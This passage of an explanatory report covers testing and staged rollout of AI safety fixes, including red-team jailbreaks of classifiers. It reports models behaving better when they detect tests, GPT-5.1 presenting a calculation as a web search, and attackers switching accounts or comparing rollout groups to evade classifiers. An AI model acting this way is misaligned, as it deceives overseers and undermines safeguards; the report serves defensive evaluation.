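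Anthropic then put a guarded model online for a week in February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the research, reports that 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours attacking it. Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every question in a subject. If all 339 had already taken part by the fifth day, the 3/n rule would have suggested that fewer than 0.9 per cent of such people could succeed. By the end of the week, 1.2 per cent had. This does not contradict the rule, because its estimate would have applied only to what people could achieve in five days.

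Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, and the company left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. The grader also made mistakes, and a corrected rerun would have changed 0.26 per cent of its results. That error rate hardly matters when one attack in ten succeeds, but it is 26 times the failure rate in a claim of "under 1 in 10,000".

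Models can also carry out test attacks. Sharma and colleagues tested an improved version of the classifiers on thousands of machine-generated attempts to get chemical weapons information, including some types it had not been trained on. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent, but increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

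A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described successors that needed much less compute. One, an "exchange classifier", reads each answer together with the request that led to it. A two-stage version uses a small classifier to choose which conversations a larger one should check, and the final version replaces the small classifier with a probe.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Serious bypasses per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
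|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The new system uses much less computing, which is easy to verify internally. The improvement in security is less certain, because the last figure in the third column comes from a single serious bypass in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. If both systems were equally easy to break and attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 15 per cent of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the organisers changed the questions and rewards between rounds.

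The choice of testers also affects what a test finds. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, after considerable work with automated tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) notes that a company's own testers know the system well but may share its blind spots. It also reports that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have. If testers with that access find no successful attack, the result is stronger evidence that the fix works, but an attack that does succeed may depend on access that no outsider would get.

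Testers also have to judge how capable the model remains after a successful attack. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two known bypasses to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. A count of missed requests overstates the danger of a bypass that makes the model this much worse, although later attackers might find one that reduces its performance less.

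### Harmless requests and lost abilities

A filter can pass every attack test by blocking everything, so engineers also need to test it on harmless requests. They can use random traffic to estimate how many users the fix will inconvenience, but it contains few of the harmless requests that a filter is most likely to mistake for harmful ones. For the medicines chatbot, the engineers should add questions from people whose doctor has told them to stop a medicine, and from people who are having an allergic reaction and need to stop at once. A retrained model that told everybody to keep taking their tablets would no longer have the original fault, but it would endanger the people having an allergic reaction.

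Ming and colleagues include such near misses in training. When Sangfor's classifier learns a new harmful subject, such as help with illegal gambling, all the harmless examples in that batch concern the same subject, so the classifier cannot succeed just by recognising the topic. Anthropic confirmed that its retrained biology classifier for Fable 5 still reacted to harmful and dual-use research requests while letting through more of the benign ones.

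Published refusal rates are hard to compare. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic says was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, about a third lower than the 0.073 per cent their table lists for the previous generation. They also compare their rate with the 0.38 figure, which makes the reduction look like 87 per cent.

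A fix that changes the model's weights or instructions can also damage unrelated abilities. Small losses, like the 3 per cent drop that made Anthropic withdraw its April 2026 prompt change, are hard to distinguish from chance. If two equally good models each answer about 80 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly, their scores can differ by as much as 3.5 points by chance. With 10,000 questions, that difference shrinks to about 1.1 points. Comparing the two models question by question narrows it further, because both answer many of the same questions correctly. Engineers who run twenty such tests can also expect about one to show a "significant" change by chance.

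### Replaying traffic and testing in the background

The engineers can feed the chatbot's old conversations about medicines to the retrained model and grade its new answers. These conversations include situations that nobody at the company would have thought to write down. If privacy rules allowed the company to keep them, it has 3.5 million from the five weeks before the engineers recognised the fault, including all the bad ones.

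Replaying recorded conversations works best for testing one answer at a time. Once the retrained model gives a different answer, the user's next recorded message no longer fits, because it was a reply to the old model. Engineers can test each answer separately, using the recorded conversation up to that point, or have another model play the user, but a simulated user may be more patient or clearer than a real one. Replay also can't show how attackers would adapt to the fix.

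In shadow testing, the new version runs beside the live one and receives the same requests, but users never see its output. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final classifiers this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025. The 0.05 per cent refusal rate comes from this test. It also showed that the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier. The company therefore knew roughly how much compute the system would need before any user had a request blocked.

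In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) repeatedly upgraded the skills of a simulated robot. Of the faults that the upgrades introduced, 40 per cent showed up only in shadow testing, after isolated tests had missed them. The same share may not apply to a chatbot, whose faults appear in language rather than movement.

Without an interim measure, a month of shadow testing would be too long for the medicines chatbot, because another 6,000 dangerous conversations would happen in that time. One day may be enough, since the old model would give the dangerous advice about 200 times. If the retrained model gave it 20 times, its efficacy would be roughly 85 to 95 per cent, allowing for random variation and assuming graders found every case. The test could also run while the chatbot was declining all questions about medicines, because people would still ask them and the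 retrained model could still answer them out of users' sight. Some users would probably stop asking after a few days, so an early test would be more representative.

Shadow testing costs more for a new model than for a classifier because the developer has to generate a second answer to every request in the test. It also doesn't show how users would react to the new answers. If the retrained model sounded so cautious that people ignored it, graders would see correct answers and miss the problem.

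### Removing parts of the fix

Many fixes combine several changes, and engineers should find out which of them are effective. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of their testers' attacks against four versions of the same system. About 16 per cent succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14 per cent against one with the usual training. Adding a classifier that reads requests reduced this to 2 per cent, and adding one that reads answers reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The first two figures are low partly because testers had reworded their questions to get past the classifiers, often making them less harmful.

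The order in which parts are added affects how much each one appears to contribute. The request classifier removed 12 of the 14 percentage points, but the answer classifier might have removed nearly as many if it had been added first. It is therefore better to also start from the complete system and remove one part at a time. If removing a part changes nothing, the developer may be able to drop it and spare users its false positives.

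Parts of a fix can also share weaknesses. Suppose two filters each miss 10 per cent of attacks. Together they miss 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but still 10 per cent if they miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their separate classifier made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone.

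The medicines chatbot has a simpler version of this problem. If engineers test the retrained model while the interim instruction is still in the system prompt, any good answers may come from the instruction rather than the retraining. They need to test the model without the instruction before they remove that instruction for users.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, recommend testing models both with their safeguards in place and with all of them removed. A model may give no dangerous answers because its safeguards work or because it doesn't know the answers. If it doesn't know them, a more capable successor could be dangerous with the same safeguards. In their small study of models that are now old, GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70 to 75 per cent on questions about hazardous chemistry, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests based on those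 questions and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent.

### From test results to expected harm

A developer deciding whether to release a fix has to consider both its failure rate and the harm a failure could cause. Blocking 99 per cent of attempts may be more than enough if users are seeking insults, but far too little if they want help with a biological weapon. *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, proposes a procedure for making this decision. The developer first states what the safeguards have to achieve, including which people they must stop and from doing what. Stating this first makes it harder to choose a standard that fits the results. The developer then describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they meet the requirement and plans how to keep checking them after release. Finally,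 it argues that the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and industries such as nuclear power have long relied on them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) works through one for an imaginary AI developer. The developer pays experts to get around its safeguards and records how much effort they need. It combines this with estimates of how many people would attempt the harm, how long they would persist, how much the AI would improve their chances and how much damage they would do. This gives an expected harm, which the developer can compare with a limit. The experts keep attacking the system after release. If they find an easier bypass, the developer updates the estimate and has a chance to respond before the risk grows too large.

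Suppose, for illustration, that a developer accepts up to 5 units of expected harm a year and its safeguards keep the figure at 1. If a newly published bypass raises the rate to 60 units a year, the extra harm accumulates at about 0.16 units a day, so the developer has about 25 days to detect and repair the bypass before the year's total passes the limit. With two such bypasses a year, it has about 12 days for each. A developer that needs two weeks to train a new classifier would miss the 12-day deadline even if it noticed the bypass immediately, so it would need a broader interim measure or stronger safeguards from the start. Peng and colleagues accept that quick repairs may be inadequate where a single answer could cause great harm, since the damage could occur before anyone has an example to learn from.

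The estimates about attackers are the weakest part of this method. The Frontier Model Forum suggests surveying experts and checking which of their guesses affect the result most. Sharma and colleagues made a simpler calculation, in which an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps would then be only 0.6 per cent. This assumes the steps are independent, but a universal jailbreak would make them succeed together. A safety case should therefore give a range of results and identify the assumption that would change the decision.

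### When good results mislead

Some models can tell when they are being tested, and may behave better then than in ordinary use. A fix can therefore appear to work because it has made the model better at recognising tests. Schoen and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, found signs of this when they trained models not to take forbidden actions in secret. The rate of such actions by OpenAI's o3 in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced the bad behaviour. Some of the improvement could therefore disappear in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments, concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

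Tests built from real traffic are harder to recognise as tests. In December 2025 OpenAI described a method in which a new model writes its own final answer to past ChatGPT conversations, from which the company has removed identifying details. Reviewers using it found that GPT-5.1 sometimes did sums with its web browsing tool while presenting this as a search, a kind of deception they had not specifically been looking for. However, real conversations contain few serious attacks, and it is difficult to recreate the files, accounts and websites that an agent was working with. An agent that finds an empty inbox or a month-old copy of a website may detect that its environment is artificial.

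Narrow tests mislead even when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. GPT-4o passed its tests in April 2025 because none of them measured sycophancy. A developer can also improve a test score without fixing much else. Anthropic has reported that Claude, working by itself, trained models to score better on public benchmarks for all ten kinds of misbehaviour it targeted, without reducing the models' abilities. This could make fixes much quicker to produce, but a system that works towards a particular benchmark may learn the quirks of that benchmark. The developer should have a different team write a second test for the same misbehaviour and keep it from the people or AI systems building the fix. The second test becomes a little less independent each time the engineers see its results and adjust the fix, so they should save part of it for the final decision.

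## Deciding who gets the fix first, and how fast it spreads

A fix that passes every test can still fail in use, so the developer has to decide how many people get it first and how long to wait before giving it to more. A small first group limits the damage from a faulty fix but leaves more people exposed to the original harm.

### Protective work that caused outages

Two companies outside AI have described in detail how work meant to protect their customers caused outages. CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for signs of attack. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it sent out an update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to gather information about possible new attack techniques, and Windows computers that received it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the update, but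 many of the others took much longer to recover. Ten days after the crash, about 99 per cent of the usual number of computers were online.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between this type of update, which had 21 fields, and the software on customers' computers, which supplied only 20 values. The company's tests and four earlier updates had all used a "match anything" entry in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing value and worked normally. The July update was the first to require a specific value in that field.

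CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, starting with its own staff and early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not take these precautions with smaller updates, which it classed as configuration data rather than code. An AI developer could easily make the same distinction between a new model and a new line in the system prompt. CrowdStrike now sends each update to a small test group, called a canary, and then to larger and larger groups, waiting after each step. The July update was routine, so an hour's delay would have made very little difference to customers.

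On 5 December 2025, a change made during a security fix caused an outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites. A serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, had become public that week, and Cloudflare wanted its firewall to inspect larger requests so that it could block attacks. Cloudflare (2025) reports that it was releasing this change gradually when engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. They did not need the tool, so they switched it off, using a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. This triggered a years-old bug in Cloudflare's older software. Websites accounting for about 28 per cent of the web traffic Cloudflare handles returned errors for about 25 minutes.

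Cloudflare's engineers had rolled out the protective change in stages, but not the supporting change, which seemed harmless. They switched off the tool with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. It had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had used it on this type of rule. An AI developer's emergency controls could have the same weakness, so engineers should test them on every kind of model, tool and classifier they may need to disable. Cloudflare declared an incident three minutes after the change but took another 21 minutes to start reversing it. Few emergencies are too urgent for a five-minute trial on a few servers, which would probably have revealed the errors in this case.

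Cloudflare had a similar outage on 18 November and had not finished the improvements it planned afterwards. It then made this work a priority under the name "Code Orange: Fail Small". One improvement lets software that receives a corrupt file either return to a known good state or pass traffic through unchecked. That choice is harder for a safety classifier, because passing everything through removes the protection. An AI developer could instead send all requests to a less capable model until the classifier works again.

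Crashes and server errors appear within minutes, so even a short first stage can catch them. Bad advice from a chatbot can take days or weeks to find, and people waiting for the fix may be harmed in the meantime.

### Choosing the size of the first stage

A simple calculation can balance these risks. Suppose a system handles N conversations a day and the developer gives the fix to a share p of them. Engineers need to see n conversations with the fix before they can judge it, and reports of problems take d days to reach them. The first stage then lasts

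L(p) = d + n / (p × N) days

Let W be the harm that the fix would prevent each day if everyone had it. Let q be the chance that it has a serious defect, and D the harm that the defect would do each day if everyone had it. The expected harm during the stage is

L(p) × [(1 − p) × W + p × q × D]

The first term in the brackets is the harm to people still waiting for the fix, and the second is the expected harm to people who have it.

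In an invented example, a chatbot handles 1 million conversations a day, reports take one day, and engineers need 300,000 conversations. The fix would prevent 140 harms a day and has a 10 per cent chance of a serious defect. The table shows the expected harm for a defect that would cause 20,000 harms a day and for one that would cause 2,000.

| Share given the fix | Length of stage (days) | Expected harms if a defect does 20,000 a day | Expected harms if a defect does 2,000 a day |
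|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31 | 4,917 | 4,359 |
| 5% | 7 | 1,631 | 1,001 |
| 15% | 3 | 1,257 | 447 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1,712 | 272 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 2,600 | 260 |

Starting with 1 per cent is the worst choice in both columns because almost everyone waits a month for the fix. With the more harmful defect, 15 per cent is best. With the milder one, immediate full release is the best of these five shares, though a share of about 84 per cent would do very slightly better, at 258 harms, and would leave some users without the fix for comparison.

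When q × D is larger than W, the best share is

p = √[ n × W / (N × d × (q × D − W)) ]

If the result is more than 1, or if q × D is no larger than W, the developer should release the fix to everyone. A rough guess at the risk is often good enough because of the square root. Halving the chance of a defect in the first example, from 10 per cent to 5, only raises the best share from 15 per cent to 22. The stage should be smaller when reports take longer to arrive, since a defect would do more damage before anyone heard about it. If reports took a week, the best share would be about 6 per cent.

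The biggest simplification is that n is fixed. A defect that does 20,000 harms in a million conversations affects 1 in 50, so engineers would see about 10 cases in the first 500 conversations. They need 300,000 conversations only to measure the much rarer harm the fix is meant to prevent, which would occur about 42 times in that many conversations without the fix. They could therefore start at 1 per cent for about a day to look for serious defects, then move to 50 per cent to measure the benefit. If the short stage caught every serious defect, the expected harm would be about 267, compared with 1,257 for the best single-stage rollout.

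The formula also leaves out everything that happens after the stage ends, and it counts all harms as equally bad. If an interim measure is in place, W should include only the additional harm the fix would prevent.

A short first stage only reveals defects that show up before it ends. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system at Uber and gives an example in which a new feature goes to 1, 5, 20, 50 and then 100 per cent of users over five days. The fault in the medicines chatbot took five weeks to recognise. On this schedule, all users would have had the faulty version for a month before anyone noticed, and four apparently successful stages would have given the engineers false confidence.

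Small stages can also delay detection. The fault in the earlier example would stand out in complaints after 112 days. With only 1 per cent of users on the faulty version, that would take about 31 years, even if the company knew which version each complainant had used. Engineers should therefore grade conversations from the first stage instead of waiting for complaints.

### Dividing requests, users, organisations or regions

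The developer also has to decide what to split between the old and new versions. It could choose a version at random for each request, which produces two very similar sets of requests. But the chatbot might then contradict itself halfway through a conversation, and someone whose harmful request is blocked could send it again. If half of requests get the fix, someone who sends a request twice has a 75 per cent chance of reaching the version without it at least once.

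Assigning each user to a single version avoids most of this, although some people have several accounts. It also affects the statistics, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. When Zhao and colleagues compared groups of users who had received identical versions of a product, a test that treated every observation as independent produced too many false alarms. They corrected this by dividing users at random into ten sets, recalculating the result with each set left out in turn, and using the variation among the ten results to estimate the uncertainty. The false alarm rate then fell below 5 per cent.

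Businesses may need the same version for all their staff, because staff share documents, instructions and sometimes the chatbot's memory. Giving each business a single version makes the comparison much slower. Suppose each business contributes 200 conversations, and results within a business have a correlation of 0.05. By the formula for grouped trials used earlier for test prompts, 300,000 conversations would be worth only about 27,000 independent ones. To make up for this, the engineers would need nearly 3.3 million conversations, and the 15 per cent stage in the example would last 23 days instead of 3.

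Dividing users by region lets a developer follow rules that differ between countries and makes it harder for people to switch versions. But there are few regions, and they differ in language, law and how people use the chatbot. Zhao and colleagues warn that a feature tested in a couple of cities can still cause trouble when a company releases it in every city. A developer that tried the medicines fix only in Ireland would learn little about how well it works for brand names used in Brazil.

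### Who should go first

Choosing the first users at random gives the clearest comparison, but it doesn't prioritise the people who need the fix most. Suppose that in the example above, 10 per cent of conversations account for 70 per cent of the preventable harm, perhaps because they mention medicines. The developer could give the fix to a random half of these conversations, which is 5 per cent of all traffic, and use the other half for comparison. Because harm is more common in this group, engineers would need about 43,000 conversations instead of 300,000, and the stage would last less than two days. If a defect in the fix would affect all users equally, the expected harm would be about 355, compared with 1,257 for a random 15 per cent.

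But the people most at risk from the original fault may also be most at risk from a faulty fix. New wrong advice about medicines, for example, would especially endanger someone who takes a medicine that is dangerous to stop. If this group would also suffer 70 per cent of the harm from a defect, the expected total rises to about 1,470, and the random stage is better. The most exposed users should therefore go first when the fix is a simple restriction that is unlikely to hurt them. For a retrained model, it is safer to test for serious defects on a small random group before including the most exposed users.

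Developers can also start with their own staff, who are easy to contact and can report problems in detail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work on difficult tasks for a long time. The model failed in ways that tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It used the failures to build new tests, trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions, gave users more control over what the model was doing, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

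OpenAI then tested the new system and restored access for a small group inside the company. Starting small again made sense because the earlier tests had proved inadequate. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on tests based on real incidents also made its behaviour safer in use. This supports testing fixes on real failures, but the company changed the training, monitoring and user controls together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

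Employees are also unusual users because they know the model's weaknesses and may notice a mistake that a member of the public would believe. A successful trial among staff therefore suggests that a fix has no obvious faults, but it is weaker evidence that the fix will protect the public.

### Spillover and attackers who switch groups

Most methods for analysing a staged rollout assume that giving the fix to one person does not affect anyone else. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) states this assumption for its method. Effects that cross between groups, called spillover, can make a fix look better or worse than it is. For example, if a user of the corrected chatbot passes its advice to a friend who has the old version, the friend benefits too, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

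Attackers can have the opposite effect. Suppose 100 harmful requests succeed each day, half of them in the group about to get a new classifier. The classifier blocks all 50, but the people behind 40 of them switch to accounts without it and succeed there. The protected group now has no successful harmful requests and the other group has 90. Comparing the two groups would make it seem that the classifier removed all the harm, although the total number of successful harmful requests fell by only 10 per cent.

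The 10 per cent figure also doesn't predict what would happen after a full release. Attackers would no longer have an unprotected group to move to, so the classifier might prevent much more. But they might also start looking seriously for a way around it. A long staged rollout could help them find one, because someone with accounts in both groups can compare the answers and work out what the new classifier blocks.

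For a fix aimed at attackers, the developer could therefore do most of the checking in shadow tests. It could then switch the classifier on for everyone within an hour or two, in stages of a few minutes each to catch software faults.

### When it is acceptable to make people wait

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, warned that gradual rollouts of new models may expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers have fully mitigated it (Fortune, 2025). But when developers roll out a safety fix gradually, the people still waiting for it face the known harm.

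Medical researchers face a similar problem when they give a new treatment to only some patients. They often justify this by equipoise, which means that experts are unsure which group will do better. A new safety fix can meet this condition. In the example with the more harmful defect, giving the fix to everyone would prevent 140 harms a day but cause an expected 2,000, so people who wait are better off on average than those who get it first. The early recipients need the most protection, and engineers should watch them closely.

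The balance changes once the first stage has ruled out a serious defect. Keeping the fix from 5 per cent of users for two more weeks would then lead to about 98 preventable harms. That might be acceptable if the harm is mild flattery and the developer badly needs a more precise estimate. It would be very hard to defend if people could be injured, especially if the estimate would not change what the developer does next.

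An interim measure can remove much of the difficulty. While some users get the medicines chatbot's retrained model, the chatbot could keep declining questions about medicines from everyone else, so the developer would not knowingly leave anyone with the dangerous advice. Comparing the two groups would then show whether the new model is better than the restriction, which is the decision the developer faces. It would not show how much of the original harm the new model removes, so the developer would need shadow tests for that.

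Sometimes people have to wait for practical reasons, for example because the developer has too few computers to run the new model for everyone. Choosing the order at random is then fair and also gives the developer a comparison group without making more users wait. In every case, the developer should decide before the rollout how long anyone may have to wait and what result would end the wait early.

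### Giving each group the fix at a different time

In a stepped design, every group eventually gets the fix, in random order. Groups still waiting serve as a comparison for those that already have it. The table shows an invented example with four groups of equal size over five weeks. The numbers are harms per week, shown in bold once a group has the fix.

| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
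|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | **25** | **20** | **15** | **10** |
| B | 60 | 50 | **20** | **15** | **10** |
| C | 60 | 50 | 40 | **15** | **10** |
| D | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | **10** |

Harm was falling by 10 a week even without the fix, perhaps because news reports had made users more careful. Comparing groups within the same week shows that the fix halves the harm: 25 against 50 in week 2, 20 against 40 in week 3, and 15 against 30 in week 4. Averaging all the weeks with the fix and all those without it gives 15 against 50. This overstates the reduction, at 70 per cent, because the weeks with the fix are mostly later ones, when harm was lower anyway.

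The stepped design shares the wait more evenly but does not shorten it in total. The four groups spend ten group-weeks without the fix, the same as if two groups had gone without it for all five weeks. Comparing two halves may also give an answer sooner, since the groups are equal from the first day. The stepped design is most useful when the developer can't supply everyone at once, or when customers would refuse to take part if they might never get the fix.

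A staggered rollout is harder to analyse if the fix becomes more or less effective over time. Attackers might need two weeks to find a way around a new classifier, for instance, so group A's results worsen while group C's are still good. Engineers then have to compare groups by how long they have had the fix as well as by date. In the last week, every group has the fix, so none is left for comparison.

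### Checking the results repeatedly

Engineers want to check a rollout often so that they can stop it quickly if something goes wrong, but ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single check. If a test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when used once, five evenly spaced checks as the data accumulate raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14 per cent, and twenty checks raise it to about 25 per cent. After several false alarms, engineers may start to ignore real ones.

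Sequential tests solve this problem. A simple one keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose one group has the new version, an equally large group has the old one, and the engineers want to know whether the new version does more harm. If the versions are equally harmful, each new case of harm has a 1/2 chance of coming from either group. If the new version does twice as much harm, each case has a 2/3 chance of coming from the new group and a 1/3 chance of coming from the old one. The engineers multiply the score by 4/3 for each case in the new group (2/3 divided by 1/2) and by 2/3 for each case in the old group (1/3 divided by 1/2).

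If the versions are equally harmful, the score doesn't rise on average, because the mean of 4/3 and 2/3 is 1. It has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the engineers look, so they can check after every case and stop the rollout if the score reaches 20. For example, fifteen cases in the new group and three in the old one would give a score of about 22.

If the new version does twice the harm, the score takes a little over 50 cases on average to reach 20. Suppose a new version of the medicines chatbot doubled the harm, and the developer gave each version to a separate 1 per cent of users. The two groups together would have about six bad conversations a day, so the test would take roughly nine days, assuming someone found every case. With 10 per cent of users in each group, it would take less than a day.

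*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a more elaborate version used at Netflix. This version compares the whole range of results instead of only the average, because an update can leave the average wait for a video unchanged while making a few waits much longer. A safety fix could similarly leave most answers as good as before but make a few dangerous. In one trial the test detected slower video starts after about 65 seconds, and in another it detected playback failures after about 11 seconds. By Netflix's account, its previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

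Netflix can get answers this quickly because so many people press play every minute. Lindon and colleagues note that the test takes longer for rarely used devices, and dangerous answers from a chatbot may be even rarer than plays on those devices. A sequential test lets engineers use each case as soon as it arrives, but they still have to wait for enough cases.

A test that stops only when it finds a problem might run forever on a harmless update. Lindon and colleagues therefore add another stopping rule. Engineers choose in advance the smallest difference that would matter, and the test also ends when the data rule out a difference that large. For a safety fix, that difference has to be very small if the harm is rare, so the test may need many more conversations.

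### Setting a budget for harm

A developer can also set a limit on the total harm a faulty fix may do during the rollout, and use it to decide the size of each stage. Li and colleagues start with this limit, which they call a budget, and a tolerance, which is the acceptable chance of exceeding the budget. After each stage, their method estimates how much of the budget is left and how harmful the new version might be. It then chooses the largest next stage, up to half of all users, that keeps the chance of exceeding the budget within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 per cent spread evenly over ten stages, each stage can have about a 0.5 per cent chance of exceeding the budget.

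As a simplified example of how stages grow, suppose a developer will accept 100 new harms and, before the release, thinks it very unlikely that the fix would harm more than 1 in 50 conversations. The first stage can then include 5,000 conversations. If none of them shows a new harm, a stricter version of the 3/n rule (4.6/n, for 99 per cent confidence) puts the rate below about 1 in 1,090, so the next stage can include about 109,000 conversations. If those show no new harms either, the stage after that can include more than 2 million.

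Li and colleagues tested their method in 5,000 simulated rollouts for each of several situations. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the harm usually exceeded the budget in only about 1.2 per cent of rollouts. But the method failed when the new version became more harmful at every stage, because it relied on earlier results to predict the next ones. Attackers who gradually learn to exploit a fix could cause this pattern. The developer could keep part of the budget in reserve, but that would make the early stages smaller.

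The budget covers only the harm done by the new version. That is reasonable for an ordinary feature, but people waiting for a safety fix are also being harmed, so the developer needs a separate limit on that harm. If that limit is reached first, the developer should expand the rollout faster or put a stronger interim measure in place for those still waiting.

Zhao and colleagues compared a similar method with simpler ones. They took data from an Uber rollout that had caused no problems, then altered it to make the results for users of the new version an average of 5 per cent worse. They ran each method 200 times on the altered data and 200 times on the original.

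| How the method sets each stage | Hours to detect the fault | Hours to full release if there is no fault | Trials that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, slow (1, 5, 20, 50%) | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Fixed schedule, fast (1, 10, 20, 50%) | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| By the amount of data needed | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| By the risk of exceeding the limit | 44 | 52 | 12% |

The risk-based method was faster than the slow schedule at both tasks and exceeded the limit equally often. The fast schedule exceeded the limit in almost twice as many trials. The difference between 12 and 14 per cent could easily be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues still recommend starting with a fixed schedule, because it is easy to set up and gives engineers more control. This also seems right for a developer's first staged safety fixes, if the stages are long enough to reveal the faults the developer is worried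 about.

Urgent changes can justify a faster schedule. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta removes types of data from the models that choose its advertisements. Meta normally removes 1 or 2 per cent a day, but allows 5 to 10 per cent for urgent cases such as privacy problems. Even at 10 per cent a day, the change takes ten days. In the company's tests, gradual removal caused about half the performance loss of sudden removal. Meta's models learn continuously from new data, so they can adjust during the change. For a chatbot whose weights stay fixed, a slow change would only give engineers more time to find faults.

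All these methods rely on being able to return to the old version when a stage goes badly. In the simulated robot tests by Qin and colleagues, rollback worked in only about 80 per cent of cases where an upgraded skill started to behave differently after activation. The figure may be quite different for a chatbot, but a developer can check by rehearsing a rollback during the first stage, while only a few users have the new version.

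## Measuring whether the fix works in real use

If a rollout ends without a rollback, the fix probably did no obvious damage. The developer still has to find out how much of the harm the fix removed and what users lost as a result.

### What to count

The main measure is the prevalence of the harm before and after the fix, but the developer should also count side effects. The table gives invented figures for the medicines chatbot a month after all users of the written version got the retrained model. A voice version still runs the old model.

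| Count per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice, written version | 190 | 57 |
| Dangerous advice, voice version | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless questions about medicines refused | 500 | 3,000 |
| Needless refusals that users appealed | 10 | 45 |
| Conversations about medicines abandoned after one answer | 20,000 | 24,000 |

The amount of dangerous advice from the written version has fallen by 70 per cent. But some users disliked its new caution and moved to the voice version, so the total has fallen by only a little over half, from 200 cases a day to 97. Harm can also move to other accounts or other companies' models. A developer can check its own products for this, but usually can't see what former users do elsewhere.

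Appeals are a poor guide to needless refusals. Users appealed 2 per cent of them before the fix and 1.5 per cent afterwards, even though six times as many harmless questions were going unanswered. A manager who watched only the appeal rate would wrongly think refusals had become more accurate. Most people who get a refusal probably rephrase the question or give up, so the developer should grade a random sample of refusals as well. Abandoned conversations are harder to interpret, because someone who leaves after one answer may have got what they needed.

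Many people who set out to misuse a system will try more than once, so the developer should count how many of them eventually succeed as well as how many requests it blocks.

Some outcomes appear only weeks later. Someone who stops a medicine may have a seizure the following month, and the developer may never hear about it. Hospital statistics would seldom reveal the harm. If 1 in 200 people who received the dangerous advice ended up in hospital, the fault would add about seven admissions a week. That increase would be hard to detect if hospitals normally recorded 1,000 similar admissions a week, because chance alone would typically move the total by about 30 in either direction. Developers therefore tend to grade the chatbot's answers and assume that better answers lead to less harm.

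### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

With so many conversations to check, the grader is usually another AI model, and its mistakes can hide most of an improvement. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it correctly leaves alone. A developer that knows both can use a standard correction from epidemiology:

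true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In an invented example, the grader has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 99.8 per cent. It flags 0.25 per cent of conversations before a fix and 0.22 per cent afterwards, which looks like an improvement of only 12 per cent. But it wrongly flags about 0.2 per cent of harmless conversations in both periods, so most of its flags are false alarms. The correction gives

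before: (0.0025 + 0.998 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.998 − 1) ≈ 0.063 per cent

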